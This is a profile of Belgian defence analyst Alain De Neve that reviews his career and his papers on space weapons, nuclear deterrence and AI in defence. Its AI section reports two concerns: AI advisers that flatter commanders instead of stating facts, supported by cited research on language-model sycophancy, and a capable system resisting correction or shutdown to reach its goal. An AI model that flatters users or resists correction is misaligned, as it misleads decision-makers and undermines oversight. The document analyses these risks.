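# Alain De Neve, defence technology analyst at Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence

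## Career, research post and public commentary

Alain De Neve is a political scientist who has studied military technology for the Belgian Ministry of Defence since 2001. He works at the ministry's think tank, the Royal Higher Institute for Defence (RHID; IRSD in French, KHID in Dutch). Most of his recent papers concern nuclear weapons, missiles and the military use of space. He has written less about artificial intelligence, mainly in a long 2021 study and a 2025 article on nuclear command. Most of the biographical facts in this account come from the RHID's page *Alain De Neve*. It is in effect an official CV, probably reliable on dates and appointments but favourable to him in other respects.

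### The institute and its research centre

The Egmont Institute's profile of Alexander Mattelaer, a Belgian security scholar who once chaired the RHID's scientific committee, describes the RHID as the hub of Belgium's defence research and technology policy and of senior officer education. De Neve belongs to the Centre for Security and Defence Studies (CSDS; CESD in French), the part of the RHID that writes for policy-makers. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel has a separate CSDS, the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy, where Mattelaer is a professor.

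According to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *Centre for Security and Defence Studies*, the centre exists to inform future security and defence policy. Its researchers follow political, military, technological and economic trends that could set off a conflict or change its course, and they publish long studies, shorter papers and notes on current events. They also teach at the Defence College and at universities, and comment in the media. The centre holds a monthly evening conference and an annual colloquium, both free and open to anyone, although high-ranking officers, academics and officials make up most of the audience. The lectures and interviews in De Neve's record are therefore largely part of his job, and any researcher at the centre would have some.

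The centre divides its work into eleven research lines, three by theme and eight mostly by region. De Neve's staff profile places him under "Defence capabilities and technologies", "Europe" and "Transatlantic relations". He works mainly in the technology line. According to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *Defence capabilities and technologies*, that line covers weapon systems, robotics, artificial intelligence, military space technology, the protection of critical infrastructure, and the defence industry and its market. This is a broad scope for the two researchers listed, De Neve and Michaela Brchnelová. Brchnelová has written on drone warfare in Ukraine, the reliability of satellite services, and space weather, the solar activity that can disturb military equipment. De Neve wrote most of the other papers listed under the line, most recently one from August 2026 on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation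 Treaty.

### Education and career

De Neve took a degree in "Advanced Studies in Political Sciences" at the Catholic University of Louvain, with international relations as his option. He tends to examine how weapons affect doctrines, alliances and treaties.

In 2001 he joined the Centre for Defence Studies, the forerunner of the CSDS, which then had its offices in the Sainte-Anne area of Laeken, in the north of Brussels. The ministry hired him as a permanent researcher that year because it wanted a comparative study of national white papers and defence doctrines ahead of Belgium's rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. A defence white paper sets out the threats a government expects, the forces it means to keep and the tasks it would use them for, while a doctrine states how those forces are to fight. Comparing these texts shows roughly how far governments agree before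 anyone asks them to act together.

The question was under debate at the time. André Dumoulin's running list of his own publications, *Production personnelle* (2026), includes a 2003 chapter that compared national white papers to see whether European defence policies were converging in their stance towards the United States and NATO. Dumoulin has also worked at the institute, and he and De Neve co-wrote a paper in 2025.

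After the white papers, the centre confirmed De Neve in his specialisation and assigned him military innovation and defence technology, the subject he has kept ever since. His title has become more specific. The author's note in his article on nuclear command (De Neve, 2025) describes him as the CSDS researcher for "innovative capabilities and technological challenges" in defence. The institute's biography also lists the armament industry and the aerospace sector among his interests. Both are long-standing and help to explain why his papers so often deal with who builds a weapon and who pays for it.

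### Areas of expertise

The staff profile lists seven areas of expertise. They differ a good deal in how much published work stands behind them.

The proliferation of weapons of mass destruction is the best supported of De Neve's research subjects. It covers which states hold nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which might acquire them, and whether the treaties that restrain them still work. His papers since 2024 are mostly on the nuclear side, with titles on Russia's submarines and satellites, China's nuclear forces and Iran's missiles.

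Space is nearly as prominent. The profile refers to both its "militarisation" and its "weaponisation". Armed forces militarised space decades ago, when they began to depend on satellites for communication, navigation and reconnaissance. Weaponisation would mean placing weapons in orbit or building weapons to destroy satellites, the step that worries arms control diplomats most. De Neve has written on anti-satellite weapons in particular, including a July 2024 paper on whether Russia's nuclear version is a serious threat.

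Three further areas concern what a modern army depends on. Cybersecurity, listed in the profile with the "integrity" of military digital networks, means stopping an adversary from reading, altering or cutting off the data that forces rely on. Critical infrastructure protection covers installations such as power grids, ports and undersea cables, whose failure would cripple a country or its defence. Energy security means keeping fuel and electricity supplied, in peacetime and under attack. Judging by their titles, none of De Neve's papers on the technology line's list is mainly about any of these areas. They may matter more for his teaching and press work than for his writing.

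Drones and military robotics are another declared specialty, but the papers with titles about drones on the technology line's list are by other researchers. Two are by Brchnelová, and Raluca Csernatoni wrote one in 2016 on drone development in the European Union. The last area is artificial intelligence, which the profile describes at greatest length, covering its industrial, strategic, political, legal and ethical challenges and its effect on the balance of power between states.

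### RMES and its three books

De Neve's public work began in the spring of 2003, when the Brussels newspaper *La Libre Belgique* engaged him as a consultant and he analysed and commented on American operations during the invasion of Iraq. Around the same time he co-founded the Réseau multidisciplinaire d'études stratégiques (RMES), a network of researchers from different backgrounds who worked on security.

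The institute credits the network with three books, on the future of air power, on the "Third Gulf War" and on the new political and strategic balances within NATO, without giving their titles. Based on library records, the air power book is Joseph Henrotin's *L'airpower au 21e siècle* (2005), number 1 in the publisher Bruylant's RMES collection, a 583-page study of how ideas about air strategy have changed through several conflicts. The NATO book is almost certainly number 2, *France-Otan, vers un rapprochement doctrinal ?* (2006), edited by Dumoulin, which looks back over the forty years since France's break with NATO's military command.

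The Iraq book is harder to identify because two collections fit. Henrotin's *Au risque du chaos* (2004) covers the political and strategic lessons of the war and appeared soon after the network began. Dumoulin's list also includes *La troisième guerre du Golfe* (2007), whose title matches the institute's phrase exactly. That title counts the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s as the first Gulf war and the liberation of Kuwait as the second. The exact match makes the 2007 book slightly more likely. Henrotin and Dumoulin have their names on the books in the RMES collection, so De Neve's best-supported link to the series is as a co-founder of the network behind it.

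### Teaching and conferences

The institute also reports that De Neve collaborates on academic publications at the Université libre de Bruxelles and the Catholic University of Louvain, and that universities and associations regularly invite him to give courses and talks on technology and global security. It does not name the courses. *Alain De Neve*, a profile on the website of CERIS, a Brussels centre for international studies, repeats the institute's biography almost word for word. The profile suggests a connection outside the ministry but adds no independent evidence about his career.

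De Neve is listed as moderator of two Royal Higher Institute for Defence events. The first, *The NEW START Treaty and the Future of Security Regimes*, was an online conference on 22 April 2021. New START was the last treaty capping the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The speakers were Matthew Harries of the Royal United Services Institute in London and Pavel Podvig of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

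De Neve, who moderated the discussion, also published a text of his own that day, *Toward A Limitless World?* (2021). In it he described arms control agreements as a way to reduce the risk that states go to war unintentionally because they misread one another. He noted that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had ended in 2002, Russia had suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and Washington had withdrawn from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. For several months, he added, New START had looked likely to end too.

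The second event was the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's colloquium *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (2022), held on 23 and 24 March 2022. Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that could select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, but the definition is disputed, and one of the organisers' aims was to clarify the terms. The programme, the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), opened with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich on the problems in the argument for human control. Alice Spazian, of the same United Nations institute as Podvig, then surveyed how far such weapons and military robots have spread. The technology line's list includes many other conferences on subjects close to De Neve's, from missile defence to European autonomy in space, but does not name their speakers.

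### Press interviews

De Neve's fullest statement to the press is *Each conflict is a formidable test bench for assessing technological choices*, an interview with Plastics The Mag, a magazine about plastics. The interview is undated, but his references to low military spending and to Iraq and Afghanistan as the formative recent wars suggest the early 2010s.

He began with armour, arguing that Western armies still relied mostly on metal equipment from the end of the Cold War, designed for frontal assaults against similar vehicles in central Europe. In Iraq and Afghanistan the enemy used homemade mines instead, and even recent vehicles proved vulnerable. De Neve partly blamed overconfidence in electronics in the 1990s, which produced vehicles that were more sophisticated but lighter and easier to destroy. Armies bolted on extra armour as a stopgap. Since they refused to give up mobility, they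 had to look for lighter protective materials, above all composites, which combine two or more substances to get properties that none has alone.

He then turned to doctrine, arguing that versatile materials encourage planners to think in terms of versatile forces. If planners expect the next major wars to take place along coasts, they will want ships that are tough, hard to detect and able to operate alone for some time, and new materials make such ships possible. He expected polymers, which include plastics, to play a key part in stealth, and he described research on conventional missiles that an enemy might not see at all.

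He thought such missiles would have larger consequences than drones, which he described as reconnaissance equipment that armies can convert for limited strikes. That judgement looks much weaker now that both sides in Ukraine have used drones to strike on a very large scale. De Neve's own research line now includes several published papers on the subject.

His warning about stealth has held up better. He reported that some analysts believe near-perfect stealth has its limits because it provokes asymmetric retaliation, and he himself called Western technological supremacy "a formidable incentive" for terrorism and for dirty, chemical or radioactive bombs. The reasoning is that an opponent who cannot stop a missile will look for a way to hurt its owner that the missile cannot prevent. He offered no case in which stealth itself had this effect. His example of the homemade mine supports the general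 claim that a weaker side works around an advantage it cannot match, but it is weak evidence that the weaker side will turn to radiological bombs.

De Neve saw a different danger in relations between states, a theme close to that of his 2021 text on treaties. The new materials were developing outside the arms control agreements of the late Cold War, which had guaranteed a rough balance of conventional forces. Without that guarantee, he argued, a race for stealth would feed suspicion among governments that no longer shared a strategic outlook. He noted that some experts wanted to extend the existing agreements to nanostructured materials, whose properties come from their structure at a very small scale, and that others wanted new negotiations, but he did not choose between the two positions.

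On 13 November 2023, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF published Marine Lambrecht's interview with De Neve about Finland's decision to buy the David's Sling air defence system. The headline described the purchase as a message to Russia, to NATO and to Europe's own arms industry. The Israeli defence ministry had announced the 317 million euro sale the day before, according to AFP's *Israel announces sale of air defence system to new NATO member Finland* (2023). Israeli and American companies developed the system together, and it can intercept ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft and drones. AFP also reported that Germany had gone outside Europe for missile defence two months earlier, when it signed a $3.5 billion contract for Arrow 3, another Israeli-American system, in the largest sale in the history of Israel's arms sector.

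### A ministry researcher's own views

The defence ministry pays De Neve and has some say in his subjects. It plans the institute's longest studies, including his 2021 work on artificial intelligence, as part of an annual research programme. The centre chooses the topics based on its research lines, the state of the world and its researchers' expertise, as well as the government's strategic vision for defence and the General Staff's guidelines. Shorter papers fall outside that programme and give researchers more choice of subject.

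De Neve's conclusions are not necessarily his employer's. Belgian defence researchers commonly publish under a notice that separates their own views from those of the institution they work for. Dumoulin's *La défense belge dans le futur*, an opinion article on the Belgian army's ten-year plan, carries a note under his name that the text does not commit the institutions he belongs to. The Egmont profile of Mattelaer, who has served as the ministry's defence policy director, similarly says that the views in his writings are "solely his own". With such a notice, the ministry does not have to defend everything its researchers write, and they can recommend policies the government has not adopted.

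De Neve's papers are best read on the same terms. In a 2025 article, he calls on Belgium and the European Union to take an active part in regulating artificial intelligence in strategic settings, which is advice to his own government and not evidence of its intentions. The title of his paper with Dumoulin from the same year describes democratic debate on nuclear weapons as a dangerous illusion, wording that a Belgian minister would be very unlikely to put on a policy document. Still, a notice of this kind establishes only who is responsible for the text. An analyst outside the ministry might have chosen different subjects or been more critical of the armed forces.

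## Publications and their subjects

De Neve publishes mainly in three of the institute's series, which differ in length and in who chooses the subject. *Sécurité & Stratégie* contains the long studies in the ministry's annual research programme, and two of his early ones run to 97 and 75 pages. The *Focus Papers* each deal with one question and fall outside that programme. They also include research by the centre's trainees. The *e-Notes* are short articles on current events. All three series carry a notice that the views are the author's own.

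Under its technology line, the Royal Higher Institute for Defence lists thirty papers by De Neve since 2015: three long studies, nine Focus Papers and eighteen e-Notes. The 2021 study is the only one with artificial intelligence in its title and is his last long study to date. This seems not to be entirely his doing, since the list in *Security & Strategy* shows that the whole series slowed from eight numbers in 2016 to one or two a year between 2022 and 2025. Everything he has written for the institute since spring 2021 has been a Focus Paper or an e-Note, the two series that leave researchers more freedom, so his turn towards nuclear weapons probably owes more to events and his own interests than to the ministry's planning.

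At about the same time, De Neve switched from writing mostly in French to writing mostly in English. Seven of his eight titles up to March 2021 are in French, while seventeen of the twenty-two since then are in English. The institute's rule is that authors write in their mother tongue, and it does not normally translate the longer papers. The most likely reason for the switch is that a paper on Russian submarines or American missile defence has an audience in other NATO countries that may not read French.

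### The long studies, 2003 to 2021

De Neve's first subject was task specialisation, under which each European country keeps only some kinds of forces and relies on its partners for the rest. In *La spécialisation des tâches*, De Neve (2003) presented this as a new model for the armies of the twenty-first century and asked in the subtitle whether it would be a revolution for Europe. Specialisation appeals to small states because they cannot afford to maintain every kind of force, but it requires trust, since a country that gives up its fighter aircraft needs to be sure that a neighbour will send some. The study followed from his first job at the centre, comparing national defence white papers, because governments that disagree about what their armies are for are unlikely to divide the work between them.

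Two years later, in *L'espace et les politiques de sécurité et de défense*, De Neve (2005) examined how Belgium could use space for security, a field in which no European country of its size could act alone. He proposed a "dual approach", with civilian and military users sharing the same systems. He covered observation, satellite navigation and telecommunications, then cooperation between civilian and military bodies. The case for sharing is clearest in observation, where one satellite can photograph crops for one ministry and airfields for another. The usual objection is that the two groups have different needs in a crisis, when the armed forces require priority and secrecy.

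The third study, *The Age of Domes* (2018), is the most speculative. De Neve assumed that social, demographic and political upheavals help bring about every technological break. He wanted to identify the trends that would shape future security systems, especially at borders, and he called the kind of system he saw emerging a "dome". Artificial intelligence already appears in this study, listed with robotics, nanotechnology and precision weapons among the technologies that the major armed forces had absorbed.

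De Neve (2020), in *New Space*, asked what it means for security, particularly in Europe, that private companies now lead in a business that states and their large contractors used to control. This shift is commonly called "New Space". He opened with SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which first flew on 6 February 2018 (he gives the 16th), five years later than the company had planned but while NASA was still struggling to finish a heavy rocket of its own. In 2017 SpaceX launched 18 rockets and recovered 14 boosters. De Neve attributed SpaceX's low prices to standard parts, which cut the number of tools and steps before each launch, and to reuse, which he regarded as the core of the business.

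De Neve accepted the label "New Space" only in part. He thought it unfair to many established firms because it implies an old space full of outdated habits, and he pointed out that several of SpaceX's own programmes depend on public money. That dependence is hard to reconcile with his claim that states are no longer in charge. If NASA pays for much of the development, the American government has changed how it buys rockets but kept much of its influence. De Neve seems to have recognised this, since the heading of his first chapter's conclusion refers to keeping a grip on the sector "through new actors". He returned to the subject in January 2022 with an e-Note on SpaceX subtitled "The Emperor's New Clothes?".

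De Neve's main argument was that Europe's independent access to space depends on the commercial health of Ariane, the European family of rockets. If cheaper competitors made Ariane unprofitable, he argued, European governments would have to buy launches from private companies abroad and would lose an autonomy they had built up at great cost since the 1970s. By his figures, launches brought in only 5.5 billion of the 260.5 billion dollars earned in the space economy worldwide, compared with 128 billion for satellite services and 113 billion for ground equipment such as GPS receivers. But satellite services depend on launches to put the satellites into orbit.

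He recommended that Europe put Ariane 6 into service and immediately plan its replacement, guarantee long-term funding for space, create an agency for advanced space research, and bring the European Space Agency and the European Union closer together. The first recommendation looks sound in hindsight. Ariane 5 made its last flight in July 2023, Ariane 6 did not fly until a year later, and in between Europe paid SpaceX to launch some of its satellites. Europe was dependent for a time, as he had feared, although the immediate cause was delay rather than bankruptcy.

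In the introduction, De Neve announces a discussion of military and security policy, but the study gives the military side only one section of about a page, titled "a forgotten military component", in the chapter on Europe's late response. The cover is dated February, but he must have completed the summary later, because he mentions the bankruptcy of the satellite company OneWeb, which filed for protection from its creditors in late March 2020.

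*Les organisations de défense face aux défis de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), the last of De Neve's long studies, treats war as one of the many areas of life into which artificial intelligence has spread.

### Combat aircraft and the cost of technology

Between his long studies, De Neve wrote several short papers on what armed forces buy. The earliest on the technology line's list, from February 2015, is about special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own or finance a particular asset. He asked how they would affect an army's readiness as well as its budget. In January 2019 he asked whether the B-21 Raider, the new American stealth bomber, was a "strategic or institutional" weapon. The distinction is useful for any large programme, since an air force may want an aircraft for a war plan or to protect its own place among the services.

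Two e-Notes from the same year deal with the alliance. In March he asked whether American technological superiority endangered solidarity within NATO, and in October he described SCAF, the combat aircraft project led by France and Germany, as a digest of Europe's troubles. In another e-Note, published in February 2021, he called the American programme for a next-generation fighter a "paradoxical expression" of the trend towards ever more technology. His framing suggests that in all three he doubts whether the most advanced weapon is the one a country needs. He had expressed the same doubt to Plastics The Mag about the armoured vehicles of the 1990s.

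### Russia's satellites and its nuclear threshold

De Neve has written most often about space weapons. In December 2022 he published an e-Note on whether China might use a thermonuclear weapon against satellites and what the geophysical and diplomatic consequences would be. More than a year later, in February 2024, American officials said publicly that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, reportedly a nuclear one.

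De Neve's *Existe-t-il une menace sérieuse de capacités ASAT nucléaires russes ?*, published that July, first reviews Russia's existing programmes: satellites that can approach and inspect others, missiles that climb directly from the ground to hit a satellite, and the S-500 air and missile defence system. It then assesses how credible a nuclear weapon stationed in orbit would be and what an explosion in low Earth orbit would do. This order makes sense because a nuclear blast there would damage satellites indiscriminately, including Russia's own, so the threat has to be weighed against weapons that Moscow could use with less harm to itself.

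In *Contesting the High Ground* (July 2025), De Neve set out the doctrine behind these programmes. He argued that Russia is trying to disrupt American technology in space and deny its use rather than match it, which would cost more. He also considered this approach destabilising, because its aim is to influence an opponent's nuclear decisions in a crisis and to keep control of escalation.

De Neve made the argument most fully in Focus Paper 60, *Russia's Military Space Posture and the Future of Its Nuclear Deterrence* (February 2026). He wrote that Russian planners treat space as a theatre of war in its own right, essential to long-range precision strikes, but that sanctions, industrial decay and reliance on foreign microelectronics have left the country with a weak satellite fleet. Moscow has therefore preferred jamming, cyber operations and other deniable methods, while staying vague about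 whether it would physically destroy satellites.

The war in Ukraine exposed weaknesses in Russia's early warning and in its nuclear command and communications. De Neve held that these weaknesses contributed to the lowering of Russia's nuclear threshold, the point at which its doctrine allows nuclear weapons to be used. A government that doubts it will see an attack coming, or be able to pass on an order afterwards, has a reason to threaten nuclear use earlier.

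Attacks on Russia's warning radars can safely be said only to have contributed to the looser nuclear doctrine it published in November 2024. Russia was then trying to frighten Western governments out of helping Ukraine strike targets on Russian territory, and that motive would explain the change even if every radar had worked perfectly. The West can discount some of what Moscow says if it is bluffing, but if Moscow fears losing its ability to detect an attack, strikes on its warning systems are dangerous whatever it says. De Neve advised Belgium, the European Union and NATO to make their satellites more resilient, which he called a core pillar of European deterrence, and this advice holds under either explanation.

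### Missile defence, Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

*The Golden Dome* (June 2025) examines President Trump's missile defence plan of the same name, which is meant to protect the whole United States with sensors in space, interceptors in several domains and large-scale data processing to connect them. De Neve sees the plan as a new version of Ronald Reagan's dream of a technological shield, adapted to artificial intelligence and warfare in orbit. He calls it a "doctrinal rupture" that could revive nuclear rivalries, sidestep space law and break up what remains of strategic dialogue.

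The worry about rivalry comes from deterrence theory. A nuclear power deters attack because it could strike back after a first strike. If its rival builds a shield that might stop a weakened reply, it has good reason to build more missiles or find ways to blind the sensors. This can happen even if the shield works poorly, since military planners usually assume the worst. Some evidence supports De Neve's view. Vladimir Putin cited American missile defence when he presented new nuclear delivery systems in 2018. But China was enlarging its arsenal well before Trump announced the Golden Dome, so the project can only be one cause of that build-up. "Sidestep" also describes the legal problem accurately, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors.

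Focus Paper 53, *The Twelve-Day War and the Recalibration of Deterrence*, followed a month later, very soon after the events it describes. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran in Operation Rising Lion, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. Two of De Neve's colleagues, Chloé Berger and Didier Leroy, had already published e-Notes on the first lessons of each operation. De Neve reconstructed the sequence of strikes, reviewed the dispute over how much damage they did, and tested several interpretations of the American operation against theories of international relations. He concluded that the American operation was at once a pre-emptive strike, a signal to rival great powers and an attempt to restore the credibility of American conventional force.

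De Neve ended with the paradox that Washington, by bombing Iran before it had nuclear weapons, may have given it a stronger reason to acquire them. The reasoning is plausible, but a stronger motive would not necessarily lead to a bomb. The strikes also destroyed equipment and showed Iran's leaders what might happen if they tried again. In July 2025 nobody could tell which effect would prevail, so the evidence supported only his cautious "may have". In April 2026 he wrote about Iran again, in an e-Note on its long-range missiles.

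*The NPT After the 2026 Review Conference* (August 2026), the latest paper on the list, makes the same argument on a larger scale. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five states may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members promise never to acquire them. The members review the treaty about every five years, and in 2026, as in 2015 and 2022, they failed to agree on a final document. De Neve blamed long-term pressures rather than bad diplomacy: the five nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, post-Cold War arms control agreements are disappearing, Russia has used nuclear threats over Ukraine, and security guarantees have lost credibility. He also cited the Iranian crisis and Washington's declining ability to lead.

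Much of De Neve's argument concerns four countries, whose experience he says has strengthened the *perception* that possessing nuclear weapons protects a state better than promises do. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia later invaded. Libya abandoned its weapons programme, and its government fell in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. Iran was attacked when it had no bomb, while North Korea has not been attacked since building one. The claim about perception is hard to dispute. It would be much weaker as a general rule, because South Africa and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons and nobody has invaded them.

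He did not conclude that the treaty itself had failed. It remains the legal basis for inspections and peaceful nuclear cooperation, and no replacement is in sight. He recommended transparency, measures to reduce risk, credible security commitments and steady diplomacy. These remedies are modest compared with the problem he described. Greater openness about an arsenal does not make it smaller, and the gap he described between what the five promised and what they are building would remain.

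These subjects dominate his ten papers from June 2025 to August 2026. Three are about Russia, two about Iran and one about China's nuclear forces. The other four cover the Golden Dome, the prospects for a European nuclear guarantee, democratic debate on nuclear weapons, and the NPT. None has artificial intelligence in its title. The institute also files several under other research lines, including Eurasia, the Middle East and transatlantic relations, so De Neve's readership extends beyond people interested in technology.

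### Emerging technologies

The technology line's list dates E-Note 52 to 8 January 2023, but the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *e-Notes* listing gives 8 January 2024. The later date must be right, because number 51 appeared in September 2023 and number 53 on 16 January 2024.

De Neve's *Edge of Tomorrow* is about "emerging disruptive technologies", NATO's usual term for inventions that could change how wars are fought. It covers artificial intelligence, advances in biotechnology, and quantum technology, which has both civilian and military uses. De Neve called for joint work through European and NATO initiatives and for urgent rules to limit the spread and misuse of all three.

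De Neve applies the language of arms control to technologies that are much harder to control. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but software can be copied without leaving a trace, and a biology laboratory may serve medicine one year and a weapons programme the next. Relying on NATO and the European Union is also difficult because both fund these technologies so as not to fall behind, and closer cooperation could speed up their military use as easily as restrain it. De Neve acknowledges this tension in calling for a "balanced approach", but he does not resolve it.

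### Co-written papers and journal articles

De Neve usually writes alone. His only co-written papers in the institute's recent series are Focus Paper 52, with André Dumoulin, and e-Note 62, with Captain Xavier Bara. e-Note 62, dated 25 June 2024, is a report on a seminar about maritime security at the edges of Europe.

His collaboration with Dumoulin goes back further. *André Dumoulin*, an author profile on the French-language journal portal Cairn.info, lists four articles they wrote together, more than Dumoulin has there with any other co-author. It gives De Neve's affiliation as the Centre d'Etudes de Défense, the old name of his research centre, which suggests that at least some of the four are from his earlier years. Outside the institute's series, his most substantial recent piece is the 2025 article on artificial intelligence in nuclear command for a Belgian military journal.

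## The 2021 study of artificial intelligence in defence

In his 2021 study, De Neve argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would matter more in advising commanders than in fighting. He likened AI more to a general than to an infantryman, though he admitted the comparison was crude. Modern forces collect more data than their officers can read in time, so he expected the main gain to come from programs that sort the information, describe the situation and help choose a response. He compared AI with electricity, radio and radar, which made whole armies more effective without being weapons themselves.

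De Neve insisted on separating AI from drones and from autonomous weapons. He described an AI application as a mathematical model trained on data meant to represent the setting in which it will work. A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board, and a person can steer one without AI. A lethal autonomous weapon system (SALA in French) would choose its own targets. De Neve complained that campaigners conflate the three, sometimes on purpose, which makes it harder to distinguish weapons that exist from weapons they imagine.

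The distinction is useful, but the forecast looks only half right, because weapons have gained autonomy too. Arms with minimal human oversight may become common on battlefields, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

De Neve saw the United States and China well ahead in military AI, with Europe mostly confined to regulating it. China's companies worked with military researchers, and its government collected data from some 800 million internet users without restraint. He put private Russian investment at about 700 million roubles, less than 11 million dollars. That figure is a poor measure of Russia's effort because, by his own account, the defence ministry and the arms industry led that effort. He thought smaller NATO members adopted AI mainly to keep operating with American forces. He wanted Belgium and its partners to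 invest in scientific training and high technology, and to agree on new rules through NATO and the European Union.

### Superintelligence and the limits of understanding

De Neve gave his fourth chapter the mocking title "IApocalypses", after the French abbreviation for AI. Much of the chapter reports other people's fears. In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that robots, engineered organisms and nanorobots differed from earlier dangers because they could copy themselves. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but a few people might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a similar warning in 2014, and many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. De Neve traced the idea back to the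 statistician I. J. Good, who speculated in 1962 about an explosion of machine intelligence, and to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman machines would arrive within thirty years.

His doubts mainly concern the people who gave these warnings. He found the warnings unoriginal and influenced by science fiction, and he thought experts share the prejudices of their time. He noted that many of the signatories were industrialists with ties to Silicon Valley, that libertarians were suddenly asking governments for safeguards, and that the alarm came almost entirely from the West. He thought the warnings revealed a society's state of mind but had no usable strategic value. The warnings could still be correct even if all his criticisms are true.

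De Neve came closer to an argument about the machines in his general conclusion, borrowing from the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. He argued that the fear of machine rule assumes that whoever knows most will dominate, yet mathematicians and researchers have never gained great power through their knowledge. The comparison does not fit I. J. Good's machine, because mathematicians live among people of roughly similar ability and few of them want to rule. A far more capable system might resist correction simply because it could not reach its goal, whatever that was, if someone switched it off.

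De Neve was more concerned that people may come to rely on systems they cannot understand. Following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, he distinguished systems that cannot explain their decisions from those whose explanations no human can understand. He reported that the most accurate models are almost always the hardest to interpret. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI to ease this trade-off by showing an expert the main reasons for a decision. In his example, a lending program may weigh several hundred variables, but three or four may be enough to explain why it refused a loan. He doubted that this would work for the most advanced neural networks. These extract millions of features from their training data, and a full list would mean nothing to the person who asked for it.

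De Neve also cited two French researchers, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, for the view that a system could give a false explanation just to satisfy the questioner. An inspector might submit the same request twice and look for contradictions, but would be very unlikely to find one among thousands of variables. De Neve still wanted independent bodies to examine such systems. He expected these bodies to struggle to recruit people who could read the algorithms, and to meet resistance from manufacturers protecting trade secrets.

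### The soldier who must refuse

He applied the problem to a soldier who takes tactical guidance from an AI system. Armies teach soldiers to obey, but since the Nuremberg trials the law of war has also expected them to refuse manifestly illegal orders. De Neve argued that a soldier can do this only with a perfect understanding of the criteria behind the machine's recommendation, and that the soldier's actions cannot be legal without it.

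If the system recommends firing on a building, the soldier has seconds to decide, and the machine's explanation may be unintelligible, untrue or too late. If the soldier fires and kills civilians, a court will look for someone to hold responsible. De Neve thought courts could apply the law as long as people had programmed the system directly, because the fault would lie either with the soldier who missed the illegality or with the programmer who had built it in. He thought the law would be hard to apply once one AI system had programmed another. Governments might then grant soldiers a general immunity for obeying machines, and nobody would be held responsible for the crime.

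His condition is too strict. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly illegal whatever reasoning produced it, and a soldier can refuse it without knowing anything about the machine. The example is convincing when an order's legality depends on facts found only in the machine's data, such as who is inside the building. Soldiers already act on intelligence they cannot check, but that intelligence normally comes through an officer whom a court can question afterwards.

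De Neve also seems to have drawn his line in the wrong place. Three pages earlier he had written that engineers can no longer understand deep neural networks. Such a network forms its own rules during training, so an error is hard to trace to a programmer even when people have built the whole system. The gap in responsibility that he expected in the future therefore already existed in 2021.

### Advice that pleases

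The idea of a "demagogic" danger comes from the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and the computer scientist Frédéric Alexandre, whom De Neve at one point mistakenly calls Laurent. They argued in 2015 that the main risk of AI lies in how people respond to it, and that its superior calculating power is no cause for alarm. As evidence that people place value on machines, De Neve described Julie Carpenter's research on American bomb disposal teams, whose members denied any real attachment to their robots but admitted to sadness, frustration or anger when they lost one. The argument is also that the less people understand a system, the more they tend to think it superior. Meanwhile, the system learns from huge amounts of data what its users hope to hear, and may end up giving advice that fits their wishes better than it fits the facts.

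De Neve himself applied the idea to war. He asked what an army would be worth if its AI advisers gave answers that pleased the commander instead of reporting the balance of forces. He also imagined heads of government who each relied on a system built to maximise the gains of their own elite. Elsewhere in the study, he suggested that designers might program a system to be obliging, or that it might learn to be obliging because this improved its relations with people.

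De Neve conceded that the risk was hard to picture in concrete terms. Later research has made it much easier, and this part of his study has aged best. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with some 1,600 participants, the flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right. The participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering. Cheng's team studied personal quarrels, not military staffs, and an army could train its own systems differently. But a commander who prefers agreeable advice would have the same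 weakness as the participants, with more at stake.

### The case against a prior ban

In his last chapter, De Neve opposed imposing a ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons before they appeared. Governments had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and he thought the talks had achieved little.

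De Neve started from the claim that autonomous weapons did not exist. He argued that what people called autonomy was automation under human supervision, and that negotiators could not write precise rules for machines whose workings nobody knew. His argument relies on a very demanding definition, in which a perfectly autonomous weapon would set its own objectives and could escape any rules that people gave it. The usual definition requires only that the weapon select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. De Neve himself cited a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 49 systems that could engage a target without human help. States can also ban a weapon before it is in general use, as members of the same convention did with blinding lasers in 1995.

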